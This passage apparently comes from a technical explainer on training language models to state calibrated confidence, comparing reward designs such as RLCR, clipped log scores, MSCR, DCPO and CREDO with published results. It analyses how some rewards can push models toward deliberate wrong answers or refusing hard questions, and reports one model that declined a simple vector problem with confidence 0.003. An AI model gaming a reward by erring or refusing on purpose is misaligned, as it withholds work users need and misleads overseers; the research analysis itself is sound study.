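| Cost of stating 1 when the truth is 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.009 |
| Samples needed to detect that cost | 155 | 715 | 5,900 |

The last row gives the number of answers needed at each of the two confidences, 0.7 and 1, before the average difference in reward is as large as its standard error (the typical size of a chance difference). This number grows as k shrinks because the penalty for overconfidence shrinks much more than the random variation in reward from whether each answer is right. At k = 0.1, training needs almost 40 times as many samples as at k = 1. A long training run may supply them, but a smaller k also makes other influences on the stated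 confidence matter more. At k = 1/3, the small bonus for sounding confident described earlier, 0.05q, would raise the best report by 0.075, three times as much as at k = 1.

Some developers may want a model to refuse questions it would probably get wrong. Refusing earns more than an honest attempt when the chance of success is below 1 − 1/k, so a weight of k = 1/(1 − t) sets that threshold at t. Tan and colleagues suggest another method, which starts with a safe reward and subtracts what it would give the same answer, right or wrong, at confidence t. Applied to RLCR, this gives V(p) = (p − t)², which rises once p passes t. However, a deliberately wrong answer with confidence 0 earns t², so an honest attempt earns more only when p is above 2t. With t = 0.3, the model would do best to refuse in this way whenever its chance of success was below 60%.

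### Clipping the log score

A lower weight can't make the log score completely safe, because a right answer given with confidence 0 gets an infinite penalty at any positive weight. Clipping removes the infinite penalty by scoring any confidence below a chosen floor as if it were the floor, and any confidence above the matching ceiling as if it were the ceiling.

To find a safe weight, compare a right and a wrong answer with the same confidence q. If the log score has weight k, the right answer earns 1 + k ln q and the wrong one earns k ln(1 − q). The difference is

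1 + k ln[q/(1 − q)],

which is zero or more when q/(1 − q) is at least e^(−1/k). At k = 1/ln 202, or about 0.19, e^(−1/k) is 1/202, so q must be at least 1/203. With a floor of 1/203, a right answer therefore never earns less than a wrong one.

If a model has a 1% chance of answering a question correctly, an honest attempt at this weight earns about −0.0005 on average. Without the floor, a deliberately wrong answer with confidence 0 earns 0, which is more than the honest attempt. With the floor, the program scores that answer as if its confidence were 1/203, so it earns about −0.0009, which is less than the honest attempt.

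In Tan and colleagues' experiments, models stated a whole number n from 0 to 100, which the program converted to (n + 0.5)/101. The lowest possible confidence was therefore 1/202, just above the limit. On DeepMath, a collection of difficult mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-3B was about as accurate with this reward as when rewarded for correctness alone. With a log-score weight of 1, its accuracy fell almost to zero.

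Clipping the confidence would not have prevented that on its own. At a weight of 1 and a confidence floor of 1/203, a right answer at the lowest confidence earns −4.3 and a wrong one earns −0.005, so the model still gets a higher reward by refusing hard questions. Removing that incentive at the same weight would take a floor of about 0.27, which would stop the model from ever reporting that it is less than 27% sure. For a floor of ε, the largest safe weight is 1/ln[(1 − ε)/ε], which is about 0.46 for a floor of 0.1 and 0.22 for a floor of 0.01.

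Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, reach the same weight by a different method. They first stated a random confidence threshold in each prompt and scored the answer by Kalai and colleagues' rule, but the model refused to answer too often even at a threshold of 0, where wrong answers had no penalty. They then had the model state a confidence and averaged its score over thresholds from ε to 1 − ε, most of them near the two ends. The resulting reward runs from 0 to 1 for right answers and from 0 to −1 for wrong ones. Apart from a constant, it equals correctness plus the clipped log score at the largest safe weight, and with a floor of 1/203 it is the reward above. The choice of ε sets the balance between accuracy and calibration here, although Wu and colleagues say that choosing a distribution of thresholds avoids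 tuning that balance by hand.

Clipped log scores predate language models. Shuford, Albert and Massengill (1966) proposed a "truncated logarithmic" score for exams. Poizner, Nicewander and Gettys (1978), in *Alternative Response and Scoring Methods for Multiple-Choice Items*, tried it on psychology students, who divided their confidence among five printed options. The resulting scores were more reliable than those from right-or-wrong marking. Rippey (1986), in *A computer program for administering and scoring confidence tests*, credits the score with encouraging honest reports and discouraging guessing. Because the options were printed, truncation only had to prevent an infinite penalty when a student assigned zero confidence to the right one. *Confidence-Calibrated Small-Large Language Model Collaboration for Cost-Efficient Reasoning* (2026) clips a different unbounded confidence reward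 to keep training stable.

When the weight and floor match, clipping removes the incentive for deliberate errors, but the reward still favours spread. At a weight of 1/ln 202, a policy can be about 13 percentage points less accurate than another and still score higher. Policy B scores 0.491 and policy A scores 0.473.

### Adding a margin for correctness

At k = 1, training can still get stuck because right and wrong answers get the same reward at confidence 0. Once a model has learned to state 0 on a question, answering correctly doesn't raise its reward unless it also states a higher confidence.

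Xuan and colleagues test two ways to break this tie. The simpler one is to lower k to 1/3, so that a right answer at confidence 0 earns 0.67. V(p) is then p − p(1 − p)/3, and its slope is never below 0.67. The other is their Margin-Separated Calibration Reward (MSCR), which pays

- 1 + β₁[1 − (1 − q)²] for a right answer,
- −β₂q² for a wrong answer,

where β₁ and β₂ are positive weights. A right answer always earns at least 1 and a wrong one never earns more than 0.

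Under MSCR, honest confidence earns the highest expected reward only if the two weights are equal. In general, the best confidence to report is β₁p/[β₁p + β₂(1 − p)]. With β₁ = 1 and β₂ = 2, for example, a model with a 50% chance of being right does best by reporting a confidence of 0.33. If both weights equal β, then V(p) = p + βp², and its slope is never below 1.

That margin looks wider than the one at k = 1/3, but the two rewards are on different scales. With equal weights, MSCR can be rewritten as

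(1 + β) × [c − k(q − c)²], where k = β/(1 + β).

It is therefore the weighted Brier reward multiplied by a constant, with k = 1/3 when β = 0.5. k stays below 1 however large β is, so deliberate errors never increase the reward. It still rewards spread, however, and at β = 1 a policy could earn a higher reward than another despite being up to 12.5 percentage points less accurate.

Xuan and colleagues trained three small models to answer questions by searching a stored copy of Wikipedia. They tested the models on two datasets of the kind used in training, Natural Questions and HotpotQA, and on 1,000 less familiar questions from SimpleQA-verified. The table gives accuracy, followed by calibration error, averaged over the three tests.

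| Model | Correctness alone | k = 1 | k = 1/3 | MSCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 35.1%, 0.61 | 22.6%, 0.09 | 36.3%, 0.28 | 37.1%, 0.26 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.2%, 0.41 | 46.1%, 0.20 | 53.7%, 0.28 | 55.7%, 0.24 |
| Qwen3-4B | 44.8%, 0.38 | 32.7%, 0.11 | 43.1%, 0.23 | 44.4%, 0.22 |

At k = 1, the models had the lowest calibration errors but lost 6 to 13 percentage points of accuracy compared with training on correctness alone. With MSCR, accuracy stayed about the same or rose. Calibration improved, but the error was up to three times as large as at k = 1.

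The accuracy loss at k = 1 looks more like a failure of training than reward hacking, which is how Xuan and colleagues interpret it. The average reward at k = 1 is accuracy minus the average Brier penalty. Their figures put it higher for the MSCR models than for the models trained at k = 1 in seven of the nine comparisons. On Natural Questions, for example, Qwen3-4B would earn 0.183 after MSCR training and 0.165 after training at k = 1. So the k = 1 reward is usually higher for the more accurate model, but training on it didn't produce that model. The tie at confidence 0 is a plausible reason. In the two exceptions, both with Qwen2.5-3B, the less accurate model earns more, but the MSCR model was still overconfident, so these aren't comparisons between truthful policies.

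MSCR also had higher accuracy and lower calibration error than the reward with k = 1/3 in all nine comparisons. Xuan and colleagues attribute this to MSCR's strict separation of right from wrong answers, but the reward with k = 1/3 separates them too, since every right answer earns at least 0.67 and no wrong answer earns more than 0. The advantage must have another cause, such as a different effective k, unequal weights, the larger scale of the reward or chance.

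### Choosing where V bends

Instead of changing the weight, Tan and colleagues fix V(0) = 0 and V(1) = 1 and change the shape of the curve between them. They arrange the resulting rewards on a spectrum with RLVR at one end, RLCR in the middle and the Brier-log hybrid at the other end. Between RLVR and RLCR are their "overconfidence" rewards, for which

V(p) = [(1 + mp) ln(1 + mp) − mp] / [(1 + m) ln(1 + m) − m].

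As the positive parameter m approaches 0, the curve approaches RLCR's p², and as m grows, it approaches RLVR's straight line. A matching set of "underconfidence" rewards ranges from RLCR to the hybrid, whose curve is p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

The overconfidence curves bend most sharply near p = 0. At m = 1,000, the slope rises from 0 to 0.78 by p = 0.1, and then only to 1.17 by p = 1. The curve is therefore almost straight for most questions, so a wide spread among them adds little reward. The hybrid bends most sharply near p = 1, so it gives the most reward for distinguishing between high confidences such as 0.9 and 0.99.

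| Reward | Largest accuracy loss (percentage points) | Cost of stating 0.7 when the truth is 0.5 | Cost of stating 0.3 when the truth is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLVR | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Overconfidence, m = 1,000 | 6.2 | 0.005 | 0.009 |
| Overconfidence, m = 4 | 18.3 | 0.022 | 0.032 |
| RLCR | 25.0 | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| Underconfidence, m = 4 | 30.9 | 0.055 | 0.038 |
| Brier-log hybrid | 36.8 | 0.055 | 0.032 |

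A model never gains from deliberate errors under any of these rewards. But all except RLVR have a slope of 0 at p = 0, so they keep the tie that MSCR removes. Moving towards RLVR shrinks the possible accuracy loss. Policy A scores higher than policy B at m = 1,000 (0.549 to 0.522), but lower at m = 4 (0.435 to 0.480).

Stating its true confidence is still the model's best choice under every reward in the table except RLVR, which does not depend on confidence. The overconfidence and underconfidence rewards are named for the kind of mistake they penalize less. Under an overconfidence reward, a model loses less reward by stating a confidence 0.2 too high than one 0.2 too low. The reverse is true under an underconfidence reward or the hybrid.

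Under a proper reward, a model unsure of its own chance of success has no incentive to lean towards the mistake that loses less reward, although Tan and colleagues suggest that it does. For any stated confidence, the expected reward is linear in the chance of success, p, so a model that thinks p is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.7 does best to state 0.5. The asymmetry matters if the model can't control its report precisely. For example, if its stated confidence lands 0.2 above or below its target at random and the true chance is 0.5, the best target under the hybrid is about 0.43.

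The training runs on three small models mostly showed the expected biases, and the models were less overconfident when the reward was closer to the hybrid. The exception was Qwen3-4B on DeepMath, which wrote many badly formatted responses. On BigMath, another mathematics collection, Qwen2.5-3B was well calibrated after training with RLCR or the hybrid. The overconfidence reward at m = 1,000, which best limits the possible accuracy loss, left it only slightly less overconfident than RLVR did.

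Accuracy mostly stayed close to RLVR's, but Qwen2.5-3B did much worse on DeepMath with the hybrid. It lost 20 percentage points on the easiest third of the questions and 13 on the hardest third. A reward that favours progress on easy questions should have caused a larger loss on the hard ones, so a training failure is the more likely cause.

### Why the reward for spread can only shrink

A developer can remove the incentive for deliberate errors with a low enough weight, a suitable floor or a margin. But no reward can keep a strict incentive for honesty without also rewarding spread, because every strictly proper reward leaves V convex. A policy gains exactly as much from its spread as it would lose by always stating its average confidence. Under the Brier penalty with weight k, for example, policy B would lose 0.16k by stating 0.55 every time.

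Lowering k makes this amount smaller at every confidence. Changing the shape of V can move it to confidence levels that few answers have, but the model then has little incentive to report its confidence honestly at other levels.

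## Can the answer and the confidence be trained separately?

The limits described so far apply to a single reward for the whole response. A developer can instead reward the reasoning and the answer for correctness alone, and use a scoring rule to train only the words that state the confidence. A single model then does the jobs of the two predictors described earlier, one that recommends and one that forecasts.

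The answer and the confidence can be trained separately because reinforcement learning adjusts the probability of each token a model writes. In GRPO, the adjustment depends on the response's advantage, which is the gap between its reward and the group's average reward, usually divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Under RLCR, all the tokens in a response share one advantage, so a well-judged confidence also reinforces the answer before it. Training them separately means giving the answer tokens and the confidence tokens different advantages.

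### Why separate credit removes both effects

An answer that is right with probability p now earns p on average, whatever confidence follows it. A deliberately wrong answer earns 0, so it never beats an honest attempt. In the earlier example with tools, training now favours the web search over the program. Writing a program would still improve the score for confidence, but that score no longer counts towards the tokens in which the model chooses its method.

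The proof that a reward for honest confidence must also favour spread still holds, but it concerns a single reward. Here the answer and the confidence have separate rewards, with a straight V for the answer and a curved one for the confidence. The calibration weight no longer affects which answer earns most, and even the log score is safe to use.

In *Rewarding Doubt*, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) trained models' confidence separately from their answers, using a clipped log score. The model first answers a trivia question. The training program then treats the question and answer as fixed input and rewards only the confidence the model adds. Llama-3-8B answered 63.1% of the questions correctly both before and after training, while its calibration error fell from 0.346 to 0.023.

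### How DCPO works

Ma and colleagues train the answer and the confidence at the same time. Their method, Decoupled Calibration Policy Optimization (DCPO), has the model write its reasoning and answer, then a marker, then its confidence as a number between 0 and 1. A response in the wrong format receives a penalty of 1.

The model writes eight responses to each question. The reasoning and answer in each response get a reward of 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The reward for the confidence is minus the absolute difference between the stated number and a target. The target is the average of the response's own correctness (1 or 0) and the fraction of the eight answers that are right. If five of the eight are right, that fraction is 0.625, so the target is about 0.81 for a right answer and 0.31 for a wrong one.

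The program then standardises the two rewards separately within the group, which gives each response one advantage for correctness and another for confidence. It uses a mask, a record of which tokens belong to which part, to apply the correctness advantage only to the tokens before the marker and the confidence advantage only to those after it.

Ma and colleagues include the group's accuracy in the target because a single right-or-wrong outcome is a noisy estimate of the chance of success, and averaging eight outcomes cuts the variance to one eighth. But group accuracy is the same for every response to a question, so training on it alone can't teach the model which of its attempts are right. Setting the target halfway between the group's accuracy and the response's own outcome is a compromise between these two problems.

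The method's theorem assumes a strictly proper scoring rule, but the plain gap between the stated confidence and its target isn't one. Suppose a model gets a question right 60% of the time and can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Each target is halfway between the group's accuracy and the answer's own score of 1 or 0, so in a large group the targets are 0.8 for right answers and 0.3 for wrong ones. Stating 0.6 gives an average gap of 0.24, and stating 0.8 gives 0.20, so the reward favours overconfidence. Squaring the gap would make 0.6 the best report, but the halfway target would still pull confidence towards the group's accuracy. For example, if the model were 90% sure of one answer to that question, its best report would be 0.75.

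### Results on mathematics

Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on the same problems with each method and averaged the results over five tests: MATH-500 and two years each of the AIME and AMC competitions.

| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4% | 0.435 |
| Correctness alone, no confidence requested at test | 60.4% | 0.248 (from token probabilities) |
| Correctness alone, confidence requested at test | 57.4% | 0.372 |
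| RLCR | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| DCPO without separate credit | 57.3% | 0.258 |
| DCPO | 60.8% | 0.128 |

DCPO was 4.3 points more accurate than RLCR and slightly better calibrated. Both scored 90.2% on MATH-500, the easiest test. On the 2024 AIME problems, DCPO scored 41.6% and RLCR scored 32.8%. DCPO also averaged three to five points higher than RLCR on programming tests and on mathematics tests of two other models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B.

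The 4.3 points can't all be due to separate credit, because DCPO also uses a different target and a different penalty for the gap. A closer comparison is with the version of DCPO without separate credit, where the difference is 3.5 points.

Another of their experiments suggests caution about differences of this size. They varied the share of group accuracy in the target from 0 to 1, which changes only the reward for the confidence tokens. If the two kinds of training didn't affect each other, accuracy should have stayed the same, but it ranged from 58.7% to 61.1%. Either the confidence training changed the answers, or chance alone can move accuracy by a couple of points between runs.

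### Stating the confidence first

*Confidence Before Answering* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces CoCA, a method in which the model states its chance of success before it starts to reason. At that point the model can judge only the question, so CoCA penalises the squared difference between the stated confidence and the group's accuracy. As in DCPO, the confidence and the answer receive separate credit.

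CoCA's early confidence estimate is useful for deciding whether to pass a question to another model. It takes about 10 tokens, compared with about 840 for RLCR on mathematics problems. With Qwen2.5-7B, CoCA was 49.9% accurate on mathematics and RLCR was 49.0%. RLCR was better at separating right answers from wrong ones on these problems, with an AUROC of 0.85 against 0.73, as expected given that it can inspect a finished solution.

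However, a confidence stated before the answer can influence it, because what a model writes depends on what it has already written. After stating a confidence of 0.003, a model may well refuse to answer, which makes the 0.003 accurate. A mask doesn't prevent this, which is the same problem as the forecaster's in the intensive care example.

The group target gives some protection against a model refusing to answer and stating 0 confidence. Suppose a model normally gets a question right 60% of the time, but one response in a group of eight refuses and states 0. If the target were that response's own correctness, its penalty would be 0, while an honest attempt with confidence 0.6 would average 0.24. When the target is the group's accuracy, the refusal's average penalty is about 0.30, compared with about 0.03 for a response in the same group that states 0.6. But if all eight responses refuse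 and state 0, the penalty is 0 again, and only the reward for correctness can move the model back towards attempting the question.

Li and colleagues trained a model for accuracy and then on the confidence reward alone. Its responses became very short, and it began to decline simple problems. For example, when asked to find an unknown coordinate of one of two parallel vectors, it replied that it needed more context and stated a confidence of 0.003.

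This collapse doesn't always happen. In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) trained a 7B model for 400 steps on a confidence stated before reasoning, with no reward for correctness and no separate credit. After another 100 steps that did reward correctness, the model's accuracy on mathematics was 78.0%, up from 76.1% at the start.

### Training the confidence after the answer

A developer can also finish training a model for accuracy, then teach it to judge its answers. Damani and colleagues tried this as a baseline to compare with RLCR. They started from their RLVR model and applied the Brier penalty only to its written analysis and confidence, leaving the reasoning and answer tokens out of the update. On HotpotQA, this avoided the total collapse they saw when they applied the penalty to the whole response.

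| Method on HotpotQA | Accuracy | Brier penalty | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier penalty on analysis and confidence only | 62.0% | 0.24 | 0.53 |
| RLVR with a separate 7B classifier | 63.0% | 0.22 | 0.66 |
| RLVR with a linear probe | 63.0% | 0.24 | 0.55 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.21 | 0.69 |

Damani and colleagues suggest that RLCR did better than the baseline because training for accuracy and calibration together gives signals that reinforce each other. Another possible explanation they give is that an RLVR model may be a poor starting point for further reinforcement learning.

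The second explanation fits the figures better. A model that is right 62% of the time and always states 0.62 has a Brier penalty of 0.62 × 0.38, or about 0.24, so the baseline did no better than if it had stated the same confidence every time. Yet the classifier found useful information in the same model's responses. The RLVR model stated confidences between 0.9 and 1 almost every time, which left reinforcement learning few other values to reward. The baseline and RLCR differed in their starting points as well as in how credit was assigned, so the experiment doesn't show that separate credit harms calibration.

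How well a separate classifier works depends on its inputs. Ma and colleagues found that theirs barely helped, with an average AUROC of 0.575. But it was a small network that received only token probabilities, and it was trained to predict the average accuracy of a group of attempts at the same question, which doesn't distinguish the right attempts from the wrong ones. Damani and colleagues trained a classifier that received the whole solution, which may explain its much higher AUROC of 0.78 on mathematics.

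RLCR has a clearer advantage on unfamiliar questions. After training on HotpotQA, its average Brier penalty on six other datasets was 0.21, compared with 0.27 for the better of the two classifiers. Damani and colleagues give three possible reasons: the model reasons about its uncertainty, it has to keep adjusting its confidence as its answers improve, and it can use the same internal representations for answering and for estimating confidence. None of these requires a joint reward, since DCPO also trains one model on both tasks at the same time, and a developer could add a written analysis of uncertainty to it.

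Bani-Harouni and colleagues found a similar result when they compared their confidence-only training with a probe that reads the model's internal activations. On medical questions that neither method had trained on, the calibration error was 0.115 for the model's stated confidence and 0.210 for the probe. Some of RLCR's advantage over classifiers may therefore come from having the model judge its own answers, regardless of how the answers are trained.

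### Reading the confidence from the model's probabilities

A model that writes its confidence as a number tends to use only a few values. Fan and colleagues propose CREDO, a method that avoids this limit by adding two special tokens to the vocabulary, one for high confidence and one for low. After the model has answered and analysed its uncertainty, the program reads the probability that each token comes next. If these are 0.06 for high and 0.02 for low, the confidence is 0.06/(0.06 + 0.02) = 0.75.

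This number is a smooth function of the model's weights, so the program can directly compute how to change the weights to reduce the squared gap between confidence and target. It holds the written answer fixed while doing this, so the model isn't rewarded for choosing answers whose correctness is easy to predict.

In one training run on mathematics with Qwen3-8B, CREDO reached 75.3% accuracy with a Brier penalty of 0.088. RLCR reached 68.2% and 0.181, and DCPO 71.5% and 0.195. Fan and colleagues also tested a simpler arrangement, in which they trained a model on correctness alone and added a small output layer to predict whether each answer was right. This model reached 70.2% accuracy with a Brier penalty of 0.111, so on mathematics it beat RLCR on both measures without a joint reward.

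Even correctness-only training seems to leave useful information in the probabilities. When Fan and colleagues averaged over the digits the model might have written, instead of using the one it did write, the correctness-trained model's AUROC rose from 0.775 to 0.864, compared with 0.852 for RLCR by the same method. The correctness-trained model could therefore rank its answers well, but its calibration error remained high, at 0.192, because its stated confidence did not match how often it was right.

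CREDO doesn't separate answers from confidence completely. It gives more weight in training to answers whose outcome was surprising, such as a wrong answer with high confidence. Suppose the model gets a question right at rate r and its confidences are truthful. In a large group, apart from a change of scale, the weighting adds

κ(1 − 2r)·p(1 − p)

to the average push towards an answer with probability p of being right, where κ is the strength of the weighting. At r = 0.9 and κ = 0.25, the value Fan and colleagues used for mathematics, this is −0.2p(1 − p). It acts like a Brier penalty with a weight of about 0.2, so a small reward for predictable answers returns. On questions the model usually gets wrong, the sign reverses and the weighting favours uncertain answers. The weighting seems to help overall, since accuracy in the same run fell to 72.1% without it.

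### Confidence training can still change the answers

A mask controls which tokens a reward applies to, but the model generates all its tokens with the same weights. An update that makes "0.6" more likely after one answer can therefore change how the model solves the next problem. Masking also can't guarantee that the answer and confidence gradients won't conflict, which is the problem Ma and colleagues designed DCPO to avoid.

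Several experiments suggest that rewarding only the tokens outside the answer can still change the answer's accuracy. Bani-Harouni and colleagues rewarded only confidence tokens, yet Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 66.6% to 65.0% and Gemma-2-9B's rose from 66.9% to 68.3%. Fan and colleagues found a larger, beneficial effect. When they stopped rewarding the analysis written after each answer, accuracy on mathematics fell from 75.3% to 69.6%, although that reward had never applied to the answer tokens. This result comes from a single training run, but it suggests that learning to criticise answers can also improve them.

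These side effects differ from the two effects of a joint reward. If confidence training makes an answer worse, the separate reward for correctness discourages the change, whereas a joint reward may favour it. When confidence training comes after accuracy training, no reward discourages the change, so a developer who wants to be certain the answers won't change has to freeze the weights that produce them and train a separate classifier or output layer.

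### What the model no longer has a reason to learn

Separate credit also removes RLCR's incentive to choose methods that expose mistakes, such as a program that crashes when something is wrong. Under DCPO, the reasoning tokens earn credit only for correctness, so training favours a slightly more accurate method even if it gives no sign of failure. A model that is right 60% of the time can then state 0.6 for every answer and still be truthful.

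A developer can restore part of this incentive by letting the model check its work after it has committed to an answer, and rewarding the check with the scoring rule. If the answer has a 60% chance of being right and the check is conclusive, the average Brier penalty falls from 0.24 to 0. The check can't lower accuracy because the answer is already fixed, but the model can't correct a mistake it finds. It also needs enough budget left for the check, and the reward on the answer tokens doesn't encourage saving any.

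This loss may be small in practice. Damani and colleagues trained classifiers to judge responses from their RLVR and RLCR models, after removing the stated confidences. Small classifiers did better on RLCR's responses, which included a written analysis of uncertainty, but classifiers with 7 billion parameters did about equally well on both. So on HotpotQA, the joint reward doesn't seem to have made the model's mistakes much easier for the larger classifiers to spot.

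### Which comparisons are fair?

A fair test of separate credit would change only how credit is assigned and keep the prompt, starting model, confidence target and amount of training the same. Few published comparisons come close to doing this.

| Comparison | Accuracy, one reward for all tokens | Accuracy, separate credit |
|---|---|---|
| RLCR and DCPO, original experiment, mathematics | 56.5% | 60.8% |
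| DCPO without and with separate credit, mathematics | 57.3% | 60.8% |
| RLCR and DCPO, repeated with three runs each, mathematics | 68.2% | 72.2% |
| RLCR and DCPO, repeated with three runs each, programming | 55.3% | 57.6% |
| CoCA without and with separate credit, mathematics | 52.8% | 49.9% |
| RLCR and later confidence-only training, HotpotQA | 62.1% | 62.0% |

The second and fifth rows are the fairest comparisons, but their results conflict. The CoCA comparison is a weak test of the theory because every response to a question has the same confidence target, so a right and a wrong answer with the same stated confidence receive the same confidence reward. Even a single combined reward therefore gives the model almost no direct incentive to prefer predictable answers, which leaves little for separate credit to remove.

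Fan and colleagues' repeat of RLCR and DCPO is the best evidence that DCPO's lead in accuracy is more than luck, since each figure averages three runs. It doesn't confirm DCPO's lead in calibration, because on mathematics DCPO had a higher calibration error (0.217) than RLCR (0.159). The lead in accuracy also disappeared in single runs with smaller models. At 4 billion parameters, RLCR scored 66.3%, DCPO 65.1% and rewarding correctness alone 66.0%.

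Finlay and colleagues standardised almost everything else but did not give any method separate credit for the answer and the confidence. On mathematics problems with numerical answers, RLCR was 0.3 points less accurate than RLVR at 7 billion parameters and 0.7 points less at 30 billion. A version of DCPO with its halfway target but no mask matched RLVR at the smaller size and was 1.6 points less accurate at the larger. So a single reward doesn't always reduce accuracy much on familiar problems. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions that none of the models had been trained on, the larger RLCR model scored 42.8%, against 59.9% for RLVR. They had chosen which checkpoint of each model to test based on its calibration and AUROC, not its accuracy.

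None of these comparisons shows a joint reward favouring a less accurate model because that model scores higher. In the three-run repeat, RLCR's own reward, accuracy minus the Brier penalty, comes to 0.511 for RLCR and 0.524 for DCPO on mathematics, and to 0.407 and 0.423 on programming. DCPO's models were therefore more accurate and also scored higher on RLCR's reward. Separate credit helped there by making a better policy easier to reach, so the experiments don't yet test its main theoretical advantage.

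## Is the less accurate policy worse for the people who use it?

People often don't have to act on every answer a model gives. A doctor can order another test, and a programmer can look something up. For them, a model that is right slightly less often can be more useful if its confidence shows which answers to rely on. The RLCR reward measures this kind of usefulness, but only for one mix of users.

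### The payoff of a user with a threshold

Suppose a user acts on an answer only if the stated confidence is above a threshold t. Acting on a right answer gains 1 − t, acting on a wrong one loses t, and doing nothing gains 0. If the answer is right with probability p, acting gains p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t = p − t on average, so acting is better than doing nothing when p is above t. The threshold reflects how harmful mistakes are. At t = 0 acting on a wrong answer loses nothing, at t = 0.5 it loses as much as acting on a right one gains, and at t = 0.9 it loses nine times as much.

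He and colleagues prove in an appendix that the RLCR reward is twice this user's payoff, averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1. Let c be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a user who acts receives c − t. When the model states q, the users who act are those with thresholds below q. The average payoff is therefore the integral of c − t from t = 0 to t = q, which is

qc − q²/2.

Twice this is 2qc − q². Since c² = c, expanding the RLCR reward, c − (q − c)², gives the same expression.

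The correctness term of the reward is twice what users would gain on average if they always knew which answers were right. The Brier penalty is twice what they lose on average by having to rely on the stated confidence instead. Suppose an answer has a 0.7 chance of being right, but the model states a confidence of 1. Users with thresholds between 0.7 and 1 then act when they shouldn't. Twice the resulting average loss across all users is 0.09, which is exactly how much the exaggeration lowers the expected reward under RLCR.

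The link between the Brier penalty and users' decisions was known long before language models. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) traces it to Shuford and colleagues' 1966 work on exams, and *Threshold Choice Methods* (2011) finds a similar relation in Murphy's work on weather forecasts. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) credits Mark Schervish with showing in 1989 that essentially every proper scoring rule is a weighted mixture of threshold decisions like these.

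### Who does better with policy B?

Policy A, from the earlier example, gives every answer 60% confidence. Policy B gives half its answers 95% confidence and the rest 15%. Both are truthful, meaning that an answer given with confidence p has probability p of being correct. A user who acts only on answers with p above a threshold t therefore gains p − t on average from each of those answers, and nothing from the others.

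| Threshold | Cost of a wrong answer, if a right one gains 1 | Average payoff with A | Average payoff with B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.600 | 0.550 |
| 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.500 | 0.450 |
| 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.350 | 0.350 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 0.100 | 0.225 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0 | 0.100 |
| 0.90 | 9 | 0 | 0.025 |

As with the threshold quizzes, A is better when the threshold t is below 0.25, B is better between 0.25 and 0.95, and neither is useful above that. B is therefore the better model for most people who lose more than a third as much from a wrong answer as they gain from a right one. At t = 0.5, a user of A acts on all 100 answers and gets 60 right and 40 wrong, while a user of B acts on only 50 and gets 47.5 right and 2.5 wrong.

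Trained models show the same pattern. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) trained copies of Qwen3.5-4B on mathematics with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a fixed penalty for a wrong answer. With no penalty, the model got 88.6% right and 11.4% wrong. With a penalty of 1, it got 87.6% right and 6.25% wrong, and with a penalty of 10, it got about 63% right and 2.75% wrong. Of the three, the most accurate model is best for users with thresholds below about 0.16, the model trained with a penalty of 1 is best for thresholds between about 0.16 and 0.88, and the most cautious model is best for higher thresholds.

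An experiment by He and colleagues compared RLCR with training on correctness alone. When the models had to answer every 2024 AIME problem, the 4-billion-parameter RLCR model got 16.3% right and the correctness-trained model got 20.8%. But averaged across ten thresholds from 0 to 0.9, the user's result would have been a gain of 0.053 per question with the RLCR model and a loss of 0.162 with the other.

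This doesn't show that the lower accuracy was justified. The correctness-trained model stated no confidence. Its prompt told it to decline to answer when its confidence was below a threshold, but changing the threshold barely affected its behaviour. A separate classifier might have warned that model's users just as well without changing any answers.

The reason a model is less accurate also matters. In the SimpleQA comparison by Kalai and colleagues, GPT-5-mini got 16.0% of questions right and 20.8% wrong, while o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. For anyone who acts on every answer these models give, GPT-5-mini is better if a wrong answer does more than about a twelfth as much harm as a right answer does good. GPT-5-mini was less accurate because it declined to answer more often. When the prompt told both models to make their best guess, it got 21.8% right and o4-mini got 20.2%. Policy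 B can't become more accurate by guessing more, because its 55% accuracy already counts every answer.

### Which thresholds should the reward count?

RLCR weights every threshold equally, but the thresholds of a model's actual users may be distributed quite differently. *Weighted Brier Score* (2024) raises this problem for models that predict medical risks, and weights thresholds unequally to reflect how clinicians use the predictions. Which of policies A and B ranks higher depends on the weights. The two would tie if thresholds were spread evenly between 0 and 0.45, and A would rank higher if the maximum were any lower.

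Wu and colleagues turn this choice into a method for designing rewards. They start from Kalai and colleagues' threshold quiz, whose score is the user's payoff divided by 1 − t. They rescale the score to keep the penalty bounded, so that a right answer earns 1, a refusal 2t − 1 and a wrong answer −1. The program treats the response as a refusal when t exceeds the stated confidence q, and the reward is the average score over a chosen distribution of thresholds.

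If the distribution has density u(t), then, measured against always refusing,

- a right answer gains twice the integral of (1 − t)u(t) from 0 to q,
- a wrong answer loses twice the integral of t·u(t) from 0 to q.

With a uniform density, these are 2q − q² and q², as in RLCR. A density proportional to 1/[t(1 − t)], cut off near 0 and 1, gives the clipped log score. *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023) derives the same two cases for weather forecasts. The log score puts far more weight on users with thresholds near 0 or 1. With cutoffs at 0.01 and 0.99, about half of the weight falls below 0.1 or above 0.9.

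The reward is strictly proper if the density of users' thresholds is positive everywhere, because any misreport then makes some users act when they shouldn't or hold back when they should. If no user had a threshold between 0.6 and 0.8, a model with a true confidence of 0.7 could state any value in that range without harming anyone, and the reward wouldn't discourage the misreport.

Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on mathematics with both distributions. On the 2024 AIME problems, accuracy was 75.5% with the uniform distribution, 70.1% with the log-type one and 70.5% with training on correctness alone. On the 2025 problems, it was 62.1%, 63.8% and 60.8% respectively. So neither reward reduced accuracy much, if at all. The two rewards aren't strictly comparable with each other, because Wu and colleagues used a different training algorithm for the log-type one.

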